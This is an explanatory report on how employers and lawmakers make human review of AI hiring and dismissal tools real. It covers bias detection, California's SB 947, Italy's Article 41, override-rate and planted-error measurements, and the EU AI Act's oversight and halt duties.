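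The recruiters also probably did not notice the bias, since Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be aiming, consciously or not, for a diverse shortlist. A simpler explanation is that they looked for different things than the AI did. The AI may have learned its preferences from earlier years, when recruiters still saw names and photos. If so, the recruiters diluted its bias without recognising it, which works only as long as their preferences differ from the AI's. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, some professionals shared the generic AI's preferences, and their review offered less protection.

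At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, perhaps because they all used the same search engine. An employer looking for one prejudiced recruiter there would probably have missed the larger skew in the AI's list.

### Why a single file reveals so little

The evidence for or against discrimination in a specific case is often ambiguous, according to *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026). A calculation shows how slowly this evidence builds up. Suppose a tool recommends half of all men. A fair version would also recommend half of the equally qualified women, while a biased version would recommend 40% of them, a ratio of 0.8. Suppose also that the reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance her tool is biased.

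The reviewer opens a woman's file and sees a rejection. A biased tool would reject this woman with probability 0.6 and a fair one with probability 0.5, so the rejection is 1.2 times as likely under bias. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's suspicion that the tool is biased rises from 10% to about 12%. A recommendation is 0.8 times as likely under bias, so each woman the tool recommends lowers that suspicion. The table shows the reviewer's suspicion if the tool is biased and, whenever she has seen more than one file, has rejected exactly 60% of the women.

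| Women's files seen | Rejections among them | Probability that the tool is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12% |
| 20 | 12 | 14% |
| 100 | 60 | 45% |
| 400 | 240 | 99.7% |

A reviewer who has read 20 files, however carefully, knows almost nothing more about whether the system is biased against women than she did at the start. After 400 she can be nearly certain, but only if she has kept count of the recommendations for men and women. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist is worse off, because each woman on it is slight evidence against bias.

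The calculation leaves out cases where a single file shows discrimination, as when the generic AI put a double minus beside a woman's gender. But the professionals who saw such grades followed that AI no less than others followed the fair one. Showing reviewers the bias is therefore not enough if nobody has told them to act on it.

Totals can mislead too. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people's judgement depends on whether they see the figures for acceptances or for rejections. People expect the groups to be equal in size and overlook numbers they could work out. If 20 women and 80 men apply and an employer accepts half of each group, 10 women and 40 men are accepted, and the same numbers are rejected. The list of accepted applicants may look like bias against women, while the list of rejected applicants may look like bias against men.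 Someone checking for discrimination needs to see both lists, or the acceptance rate for each group.

### Dividing the work

A reviewer who sees only one applicant's file is best placed to check the facts about that applicant, such as a missing qualification or a bad transcript, and any reason the tool gives for its score. She can't be expected to notice that the tool rejects women slightly too often. A designated overseer, or an analyst who reports to one, needs to check for that using acceptance rates for each group.

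Those rates should cover both the tool's recommendations and the final decisions, because the Joint Research Centre's experiment found bias from both the tool and the reviewers. The overseer should look at the reviewers if only the final decisions are skewed, but replacing a reviewer won't remove skew that is already in the recommendations.

The overseer also needs separate figures for each kind of job, as the pymetrics data showed earlier. When Kaya and Bogers compared women and men in the same occupation at Jobindex, women were more likely than men to get a message in 13 of 87 job categories and less likely in the rest. The ratio of women's rate to men's was 2.43 for medical secretaries and 0.59 for electricians.

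Someone must also hold the data needed to check for discrimination, such as each applicant's gender. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names. This worked well for gender in Denmark, where their method could assign a gender to 94.5% of the people they tested it on. An employer that wants to hide such details from reviewers and still check for discrimination would do better to store them separately, where only the overseer can see them.

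Bias is harder for small employers to detect. In the worked example, even 100 women's files were not enough to settle the question, and a firm with 30 applicants for each job may need years to collect that many. A vendor that sells the same tool to many firms can collect the data much sooner, though a problem at one employer or in one kind of job may not show up in its totals. A small firm therefore has to ask the vendor for rates by group and by type of job, because its own reviewers are unlikely to see enough files to discover the bias.

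## How to tell a real review from rubber-stamping

When a personnel file is marked "reviewed by a manager," the manager may have spent an hour on the evidence or just clicked once. In autumn 2026, California and Italy both adopted rules that require a person to take part in certain decisions about workers, so their lawmakers had to say how much that person must do. Employers also need measurements to know whether their own reviewers check anything. The most obvious measurement, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is easy to misread.

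### What a ban on "solely" automated decisions leaves open

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Dagnino's *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, an analysis of Italy's new rules, lists three exceptions: the person consents, a specific law allows the decision, or the decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract. Consent normally doesn't count at work, because the employer has so much more power than the worker. The contract exception matters more, because European privacy regulators suggested in their 2018 guidelines that it could apply to selecting candidates.

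If one click by a manager takes a decision outside a ban on "solely" automated decisions, the employer can comply in a few seconds and the worker gains nothing. Such a rule also needs a test of whether the person had a real part in the decision, and California and Italy have written different ones.

### California's duty to corroborate

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. The reviewer can't block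 the dismissal itself, because the employer may still dismiss the worker on other grounds.

An employer that relied primarily on a system must also tell the worker so in writing, state that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

The duty to corroborate is weaker than it sounds because the reviewer may use the data that produced the output, as well as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. In the case of the warehouse picker with the broken scanner, a personnel officer could open the scanner log, see several slow weeks and confirm that the software added them up correctly. She would arguably have corroborated the dismissal without asking the supervisor, who knows about the scanner. The log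 is misleading, and the act would bar its use if she concluded that it was, but nothing in the log would lead her to that conclusion. The picker could tell her, but the act gives him notice only once the employer has decided, and it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider.

Earlier proposals were stricter. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 predecessor at one stage barred employers from relying primarily on a system at all and gave workers a right to appeal. Newsom vetoed that bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, an early version of SB 947 required an independent investigation whenever a system's output assisted the decision. The final act replaced the investigation with corroboration, and "assist" with "primarily". *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, still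 describes the bill as requiring human verification when systems assist in such decisions, which is broader than the text that became law.

The act doesn't define "primarily", and the courts will probably have to settle its meaning, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The word can be hard to apply. Suppose an employer ranks workers by a total in which the software's score counts for 40% and the supervisor's rating for 60%. If the software's scores run from 0 to 100 and the supervisor rates everyone between 70 and 80, the software can move a worker's total by 40 points and the supervisor by only 6. The software then decides almost entirely who comes last, even though the supervisor's rating has more weight.

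A manager also relies on the software when it selects which files she reviews, even if she reads them carefully. If it flags ten of 500 pickers and she dismisses two after reading the ten files, she used the files to choose those two but relied on the software to rule out the other 490, some of whom may have worse records.

These ambiguities would help employers more if workers had to prove reliance. Under the act, once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely on it primarily or that it followed the rules on review and notice. An employer without records of what its reviewers did will find either hard to prove. (The clause has a drafting flaw, because its opening words refer to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions and leave out dismissals. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows legislators removing "deactivation" from the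 bill's summary late in the process, so the word is probably a leftover, but an employer could still try to use it.)

The penalty is only $500 per violation, so forty dismissals without corroboration would cost an employer $20,000 if each counted as one violation. A public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. A second commentary in the National Law Review criticises the act because workers can't sue on their own behalf for lost wages or distress. They can sue for the civil penalties on the state's behalf, under a separate California law.

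### Italy's test of real power

Article 41 of Italy's Legislative Decree 179/2026, which has applied since 23 October 2026, covers final decisions to start, change or end someone's employment, including performance assessments and disciplinary measures. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* explains that a natural person with "effective and autonomous decision-making powers" must make these decisions, and that an employee's consent doesn't remove the requirement. A decision that breaches it is void. Employees can also ask a person to explain a decision, including AI's role in it and the main parameters used.

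Italy's test requires the reviewer to have what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, while California's concerns what she does with the evidence and requires a limited form of what they call epistemic access.

A manager with full authority might still sign whatever the software proposes, and Italian lawyers think this would fail the test. The *National Law Review* article advises employers to check that the person can understand the information behind an output, weigh it against the individual's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. On that reading, the personnel officer who looked only at the scanner log would probably fall short. Ugo Ettore Di Stefano, a lawyer quoted in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), says a company can't satisfy the rule by pointing to a human signature, and would have to prove that a process with defined roles led to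 it. The rule is very new, and courts may read it differently.

Dagnino considers the change modest because he thinks the GDPR already led to much the same result, and Article 41 mainly closes the contract exception for the decisions it covers. Article 41 also applies only to some of the AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. But nullity changes the employer's incentives, because an Italian employer that skips the review may find that the dismissal never took legal effect, whereas a Californian one risks a penalty.

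| | California, SB 947 | Italy, Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Discipline and dismissal | Hiring, changes to the job, assessment, discipline and dismissal |
| When a person must take part | When the employer relies primarily on the output | Whenever a covered AI system contributes to a final decision |
| The person's task | Corroborate the decision, if need be from the system's own data | Make the final decision with real and independent power |
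| Main consequence of a breach | $500 civil penalty per violation | The decision is void |
| Applicants whom software screens out | No right to human review | No right to human review under this article |

### The rejected applicant

SB 947's review duty doesn't cover hiring. The Italian rule mentions hiring but excludes the search for and selection of candidates. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) notes that this exclusion applies even when a candidate goes no further as a result. The woman whose bad microphone spoiled her transcript would have no claim to a human decision under either rule.

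Italy added the exclusion after its first draft. Canella Camaiora's *Artificial intelligence and employment* traces its announcement to a government press release of 4 August 2026, and Dagnino says it followed requests made while parliament was examining the draft. He calls it pragmatic, because screening is one of the main uses of AI and early users often do it without human involvement. A stricter rule might take much more staff time. Based on the pymetrics figures, reviewing every rejection would take more than 80 hours for an average position.

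Dagnino nevertheless finds the exclusion hard to justify, because a candidate loses the job whether the rejection comes at the first stage or the last. The exclusion also doesn't define the last stage. He asks whether an employer may let AI narrow the candidates to two and then have a manager choose between them on its recommendation. The amended text also uses both "final" and "definitive" for decisions, and he worries that employers could exploit the difference to escape the ban in other areas, such as discipline.

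Privacy and discrimination law still protect rejected applicants in Italy, including through Article 22 of the GDPR, which has a contract exception. Di Stefano thinks it is unclear whether these applicants can demand an explanation under the new decree, which expressly grants that right only to workers. In California, SB 947 leaves in force discrimination law and the state privacy regulator's separate rules on automated decisions.

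### Recruiters who feel in control

Even where the law requires a person to make a real decision, that person's own account of it may be unreliable. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who had used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to recruit staff. The interviews took place between September and December 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Most of the recruiters felt that hiring decisions were theirs alone, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

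Recruiters' descriptions of their work often suggested that they weren't really reviewing the tool's decisions. One said her office's screening tool was a filter that saved her time, and that she didn't necessarily have to double-check whom it filtered out. Another said her AI agent approved about 15% of applicants by itself, and that she could "almost blindly" pass them on to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to do. On Sterz and colleagues' account, her reasoning is backwards, because accepting responsibility doesn't give anyone the power or knowledge that real responsibility requires.

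The first recruiter's habit is the more worrying of the two, because nobody will interview the applicants whom the filter wrongly removes.

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shaped what recruiters looked at before they made a decision. One director of recruitment used Google's Gemini to transcribe his conversation with a hiring manager and turn it into interview questions and scoring guides, which needed little further work. Another recruiter put AI summaries of his interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager. The full transcripts were available, but he said people very rarely went back to them.

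That hiring manager might disagree with half of the recommendations she receives and still depend on software for nearly everything she knows about the candidates. The same problem could undermine corroboration under SB 947. If a supervisor has an AI tool draft evaluations from activity data, a personnel officer may check a dismissal score against an evaluation that comes from the same data. The act lists supervisors' evaluations as a valid source and doesn't require them to be independent of the system.

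Some recruiters did push back against software, though not always by checking its results. They had come to distrust applications that looked too polished, and one treated bold type as a warning sign that AI had written the résumé. Others relied on "gut instinct" or on whether a candidate suited the company's culture. A recruiter who rejects a highly rated applicant because of bold type has overridden the software without examining the case.

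A reviewer can also agree with the software after checking its recommendation properly. One executive had not wanted to hire an applicant because somebody on her team already knew the person. The executive hired the applicant after ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well on take-home assessments, which gave the executive separate evidence that the recommendation was sound.

Surati and colleagues relied on people's recollections and did not observe anyone at work or compare decisions with a right answer. They contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19, so the results can't show how common these habits are. The results still give an employer good reason not to judge whether its reviews are real by asking reviewers if they feel in charge.

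### What an override rate can tell an employer

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. If they change ten of 1,000 recommendations, the rate is 1%. The rate is easy to calculate because the software usually records both the recommendation and the decision, but what it shows about the quality of review depends on how often the system is wrong.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong recommendations | Wrong decisions left if all ten overrides are corrective | Wrong decisions left if all ten are harmful |
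|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 190 | 210 |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 20 |

If the system errs in 20% of cases, a 1% override rate is alarming even if all ten overrides in 1,000 cases were correct. Reviewers have caught at most 10 of the 200 errors, and at least 190 people have received a wrong decision that a reviewer approved. If the system errs in 1% of cases, perfect reviewers would have the same 1% override rate. In general, the share of errors that reviewers caught can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

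A low override rate can prove that reviewers are missing errors, but reviewers with a high rate may still be overriding the wrong recommendations. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overrode about 26 in 100 recommendations from a tool that was wrong on 15, and they made its results worse. A target for overrides would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by overriding recommendations at random.

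To use the calculation, an employer needs an estimate of the system's error rate, which it can get by asking experienced people to judge a random sample of files without seeing the system's recommendations. These people make mistakes too, so someone has to look into each disagreement with the system. In a sample of 200 files, 40 confirmed errors would put the true rate between about 15% and 26%, which is imprecise but enough to show that a 1% override rate is too low.

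Since an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, an "error" in hiring can only mean that the recommendation used wrong facts or misapplied the employer's own criteria. The facts are easier to establish in discipline and dismissal, because the employer can find out, for example, whether a scanner was broken.

Comparing reviewers also helps if they receive their files at random. Suppose a team changes 5% of recommendations on average and one member has changed none. After 50 files this means little, since a reviewer who normally changes 5% would have an 8% chance of changing none. After 400 files the chance is about one in a billion. She may be right to agree so often, and her colleagues may change too many recommendations, but somebody should read a few of her files to find out.

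### Time, opened files and written reasons

Time per case is most useful for ruling out a real review. A manager who approves 40 proposed warnings in ten minutes has spent an average of 15 seconds on each and can't have read the workers' files. Longer times are harder to interpret because she may have been doing something else. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters spent nearly as long on an application with the better tool as with no tool, so average time wouldn't have shown how poorly they were using it.

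A log of which documents the reviewer opened is more specific, though it doesn't prove that the reviewer read them. In the company where people seldom went back to interview transcripts, such a log would show that hiring managers were deciding from AI summaries. It would also show whether they opened the transcript more often when a summary was vague or contradicted the résumé, as a careful reader would.

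Written reasons can be more informative than either if they contain something the software didn't supply. For example, "Supervisor confirms that the scanner worked on all five days" records a check that somebody else can repeat, while "Performance below target" only restates the score. An employer should ask for reasons when reviewers agree with the software as well as when they override it, because otherwise agreeing becomes the easier choice.

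Reasons are also becoming easier to fake. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed had a bot summarise parts of her conversations with candidates and used the text to fill in their scorecards. An auditor who reads such a scorecard can't tell whether the recruiter formed the judgement or pasted it in. A short conversation about a few randomly chosen cases would be a better test, because someone who examined a file last week should be able to say what she looked at and what would have changed her mind.

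### Planting errors on purpose

The most direct test is to give reviewers files with known errors and count how many they catch. An employer might add a case in which the software misread ten years of experience as one year, or a proposed warning that counts days when the worker was on approved leave. Reviewers should know that some files are tests, but not which ones. The employer must remove the test files before anyone acts on them, and a test dismissal should never name a real employee.

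Small tests can expose only severe failure. If a reviewer misses all ten planted errors, the employer can be 95% confident that she catches fewer than about 26% of such errors. If she catches ten out of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Most employers would therefore do better to combine a whole team's results.

The test also needs files on which the software is known to be right, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation would catch every planted error. Suppose a team changes 60% of the planted errors and 5% of the correct files, and overrides 10% of ordinary recommendations. If *e* is the share of ordinary recommendations that are wrong, then

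0.60 × *e* + 0.05 × (1 − *e*) = 0.10

and *e* is about 9%. In 1,000 ordinary files, the software makes about 91 errors. The reviewers correct 55 of them and miss 36, and they also change 45 right recommendations to wrong decisions. They leave 81 wrong decisions where the software alone would have made 91.

Reviewers remove a net total of only ten errors in 1,000 cases, even though their 10% override rate looks almost ideal for a system that errs in 9% of cases. Most of the loss comes from reviewers changing 5% of the correct files. That small rate matters because correct files outnumber wrong ones by ten to one. This employer would gain more from helping its reviewers leave good recommendations alone than from urging them to be more suspicious.

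Planted errors may also improve reviews when the system is so accurate that careful checking rarely finds a real error. If one file in 20 contains a planted error, a careful reviewer has something to find each day, and the employer can see who finds it.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, but invented errors are often too obvious. Old cases where an appeal or complaint exposed a mistake make better tests, once someone has changed the names and details. They still cover only the kinds of error that somebody has noticed before. If no applicant has ever complained about a garbled transcript, nobody will think to plant one, so planted errors can't replace the random sample of ordinary files.

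## The authority to override a decision and to halt a system

Finding an error helps an applicant only if the person who finds it can act on it. Acting on it requires formal power, technical means and practical freedom. A recruitment manager has formal power if her employer has authorised her to change the software's decisions. She has the technical means if the software lets her move a rejected applicant back onto the shortlist, and practical freedom if she can do so without her manager punishing her.

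Employers can give overseers formal authority, the technical means to use it, or protection when they do, without providing all three. A firm might give the recruitment manager written authority to overturn rejections but buy software that deletes applicants' files when it rejects them. Or a supervisor might be able to cancel an automated warning but know that the last colleague who did so had to spend an afternoon justifying it to the regional director. The EU's AI Act deals with formal authority and technical means, and an EU directive on platform work also protects the people who use them.

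### What the AI Act requires

The act gives separate duties to the company that provides a system and the company that uses it. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, a category that includes software for recruiting people and evaluating their work. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

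- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In the video-interview example, the hiring manager overrides the output if she invites an applicant despite a low score, and reverses it if she withdraws a rejection that has already been sent. A stop button for a screening tool could be a setting that prevents it from scoring any more applicants. A sensible "safe state" would hold all rejections until a person has decided what to do with the waiting applications.

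A vendor can build a button to halt the system, but the employer must decide who may press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't define support, which could include time, staff and a manager who backs the overseer up.

Article 14 also lets vendors leave some safeguards for the employer to set up, provided the vendor identifies them before selling the system. Before buying, an employer should therefore ask which controls are built into the software and which it has to set up itself.

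An employer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. The employer must also inform the vendor and the national regulator without undue delay. It doesn't need proof, and since protection from discrimination is a fundamental right, strong signs of bias should be enough. In the earlier worked example, an overseer who had counted the outcomes of 100 women's files put the probability of bias at 45%, which is arguably a reason to suspend the tool.

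The duty to suspend falls on the employer as a whole, and Article 26 doesn't specify who inside the firm may make the decision. A firm that hasn't chosen someone in advance will have to do so while the tool is still running.

### The delay to December 2027

Employers do not have to comply with these duties yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note on employment, an amending regulation has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems used in recruitment, personnel management and performance evaluation. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not amend Article 14 or Article 26, so the duties themselves are unchanged.

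Many tools will remain exempt even after the later date. Under the adopted text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the act will cover a high-risk system already on the market or in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly. A private firm that installs a screening tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for years without assigning an overseer. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a city council's hiring software, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

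Other rules still apply in the meantime, including the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions. Cuatrecasas adds that collective agreements can set stricter standards than the AI Act, so a union could negotiate a right to halt a tool well before 2027. Because of the postponement, the act won't require employers to assign an overseer until December 2027, although they must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

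### Stronger protection for platform overseers

The Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. It requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about individuals, and to give those staff the authority to override the decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such protection, unless courts interpret "necessary support" to include it.

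The directive reserves some decisions for people, including decisions to suspend or close a worker's account. According to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*, people must take or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions. Italy's new rule similarly requires a person to make certain decisions about employees.

Workers get these protections only once their member state writes the directive into national law. According to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), the EU adopted the directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to do so. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress as slow in August 2026. The main provisions of the Czech draft law were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline.

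In May, Germany was still drafting its law to implement the Platform Work Directive and had no plans to extend it beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). The commentary in Internet Policy Review finds that the German debate has increasingly narrowed to the legal classification of platform workers, leaving less attention for the rules on algorithms. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, describe uncertainty over how member states will implement the directive.

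The directive does not protect a warehouse picker with an ordinary employment contract. If his supervisor overrides an automated warning and the site manager retaliates, the supervisor has to rely on general employment law or a collective agreement for protection.

### Whether the overseer needs a name

None of these texts requires an employer to appoint one named individual. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, and Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own resources, so a team that shares the work on a rota could comply. The act sets no number of overseers for hiring or dismissal. It does so only for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

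An employer still has to assign the work to specific people. A policy that makes "the HR department" responsible, without saying who in the department does what, probably isn't enough. California's SB 947 requires employers to give workers a person to contact but does not make that person an overseer.

Naming an overseer has practical benefits even where the law doesn't require it. A recruiter who finds a fault needs to know whom to call, and the overseer needs to know that the decision to stop the tool is hers. A firm should also name a deputy, because the tool may still be running when the overseer is away.

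### What an overseer does in hiring

In their framework, Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's job more concretely than the legislation does. In their hiring example, they split it between a hiring manager, a technician and a compliance officer.

| Role | What this person watches | What this person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Transcription errors, audio quality and accents in individual interviews | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
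| Technician | Performance and fairness measures across applicants, including changes in scores for subgroups | Warn the other two and stop the evaluation module |
| Compliance officer | Reported problems, to decide whether they are fairness issues | Warn the other two, stop the module and suggest remedies |

The hiring manager reports problems with individual applicants to the other two, who tell her about problems that affect whole groups. She must also fill the job quickly, and Gaube and colleagues list her limited time as a reason she might miss faults. Her employer therefore asks her to slow down and check the tool while judging her partly on speed.

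All three decide for themselves when to intervene, and the example doesn't specify when the technician or the compliance officer must stop the tool. Written triggers would keep those two from waiting for each other. For instance, the technician might have to stop the tool if transcription errors double from one week to the next, and the compliance officer might have to stop it if a group's acceptance rate falls below a set level.

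In the framework's air traffic control example, by contrast, front-line controllers can disable a malfunctioning system themselves. They need that power because aircraft in flight can't wait while a technician investigates. Hiring is rarely so urgent, but the hiring manager may be the first to see a batch of garbled transcripts. An employer could let her pause the tool for her own vacancy and leave the decision about other vacancies to the technician.

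An overseer may not have to stop the whole tool. In a radiology example, Gaube and colleagues describe a clinical lead who suspends AI only for the conditions where it has gone wrong. An employer could stop the software from scoring interviews with poor audio and have people assess those applicants. This would interrupt much less work than a complete halt, so an overseer might be more willing to do it.

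Before halting a tool because it discriminates, an overseer usually needs data on the groups it affects. The regulation amending the AI Act adds Article 4a, which allows but doesn't require employers that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not suffice. They also can't pass the data to anyone else, which will make it harder for small employers to combine their figures through a vendor.

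### Why halting differs from overriding

Suppose a software update breaks the transcription module, and the tool starts wrongly rejecting 50 people a day. The compliance officer notices, but only a committee can stop the tool, and it doesn't meet for 30 days. By then the tool will have wrongly rejected another 1,500 people.

Overrides can't make up for this delay. If reviewers read every rejection and correct 60% of the errors, 20 people a day are still wrongly rejected, or 600 over the 30 days. If the tool rejects 500 people a day and each file takes five minutes to read, the reviews would also take nearly 42 hours of reviewers' time a day.

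Halting the tool doesn't repair the damage, however. If the fault began ten days before anyone noticed, the tool has already wrongly rejected 500 people, and somebody must find and review their files. Article 26 will help by requiring employers to keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. An employer that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to trace the people affected by an older fault.

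A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should override a recommendation only if she thinks it is probably wrong. But an overseer can reasonably pause a tool on a much weaker suspicion, because it is easier to resume sending rejections than to track down people who received them by mistake.

Suppose an employer considers one wrong rejection as bad as making 100 applicants wait an extra day. Holding 500 rejections for a day then does as much harm as five wrong rejections, and leaving a faulty tool on does ten times that much. So the overseer should pause the tool if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the fault is real.

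If an overseer always pauses the system when the chance of a fault is just above 10%, about nine out of ten pauses will be false alarms. If her employer treats each one as a blunder, she will soon start waiting for proof before she acts. The employer should judge her on whether she had good reason to suspect a fault, even when there turns out to be none.

A pause also creates a large backlog if nobody follows it up. After 30 days, 15,000 applicants would be waiting for an answer, and reviewing their files by hand would take 1,250 hours. One person should therefore be able to pause the tool immediately, and somebody with the right expertise should decide within a day or two whether to restart it. A committee can still decide whether to repair or replace the tool, but a monthly meeting is too slow for decisions about pausing or restarting it.

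### When managers discourage overrides

TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions, including the belief that overseers have the authority to decide. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Many of the paper's examples come from public services and transport, but several apply equally well to personnel departments.

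Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. In some offices, managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

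Performance targets can prevent overrides even when managers haven't banned them. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent the recipients automated debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but TechDispatch reports that many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded the number issued over accuracy. A hiring manager with a target for filling vacancies faces similar but milder pressure.

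Overseers may also fear what will happen if they override a recommendation that later turns out to be right. A simple calculation shows how much this fear can matter. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's own judgement, that the recommendation is wrong. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will override it when

*p* × (blame for approving an error) > (1 − *p*) × (blame for a mistaken override)

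The table shows how sure she must be that the software is wrong before she overrides it.

| Blame for a mistaken override, compared with blame for approving an error | How sure she must be |
|---|---|
| Four times as much | More than 80% |
| The same | More than 50% |
| A quarter as much | More than 20% |

If an overseer's manager blames her four times as much for a mistaken override as for a mistaken approval, she will approve a dismissal even when she is 75% sure that the software is wrong. She has the formal authority to override it and a working stop button, but no reason to use either. If he blames her only a quarter as much for a mistaken override, she will override too often, rejecting even some recommendations that are nearly 80% likely to be right.

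The best policy for accuracy is to treat wrong approvals and wrong overrides alike. Protection from reprisal, as in the Platform Work Directive, brings an employer closer to that by reducing the penalty for overriding. Asking for written reasons for approvals as well as overrides also helps. Just telling reviewers that they are accountable may achieve little, since it made no difference to the performance of the pilots Mosier and colleagues tested.

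Reviewers care about more than blame, and many would refuse to dismiss someone they believed innocent, whatever their manager thought. But an employer that relies on this is asking its overseers to be brave, and most people probably won't oppose a manager over a routine case such as a slightly unfair ranking.

### Blame without control

An employer can also blame an overseer for errors she had no realistic chance of preventing. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, which TechDispatch quotes, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system.

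The paper describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching television on her phone, and that Uber's design did not adequately ensure that she was monitoring the road. The driver did fail to watch the road, but a company that blamed only her could expect another driver to fail in the same way.

The equivalent in a personnel department would be a reviewer who approves a wrongful dismissal while working through 300 files due by Friday. TechDispatch recommends looking beyond the person to the underlying causes of such failures. The employer should ask why she had 300 files, whether the relevant evidence was on her screen, and what happened to the last person who missed the deadline. If a colleague with the same workload would probably have made the same mistake, disciplining her won't prevent similar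 mistakes.

Some overseers are never given any power. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. An AI ethics board that can only advise a personnel director is similarly limited, and an employer shouldn't present it as proof that people control the employer's tools.

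The AI Act places its duties on the companies that supply and use a system, so an employer can't escape them by blaming the overseer. The employer could still discipline her, however. She can protect herself to some extent by keeping a written record of each time she asked to halt the tool and who refused. The record would also help a regulator establish when the employer first had reason to suspect a fault.

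### Does authority improve decisions?

Human reviewers need some authority to correct decisions, but more authority doesn't necessarily lead to better ones. An override replaces the software's judgement with a person's, so if both kinds of mistake matter equally, overrides improve decisions only when more than half of them are right. By the rough estimate given earlier, only about 8 in 26 overrides were right among Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better tool. Those recruiters had the final say and no manager to discourage them, and they would have made more right decisions with less freedom to disagree.

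The personnel professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also had the final say, and they too appeared to choose slightly worse than the software. Neither experiment tested the effect of authority, because everyone in both had it. A proper test would give all reviewers the same files and tool, but let half make binding decisions and the other half only advise. People might check more carefully when their decision is binding, but they might also be more cautious about disagreeing with the software, since they would be responsible for any mistake.

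The public-service cases cannot replace that test. Polish managers suppressed some overrides, but the case doesn't show how many of those overrides would have been right. TechDispatch also cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Like any override rate, this figure means little without an estimate of how often the system is wrong.

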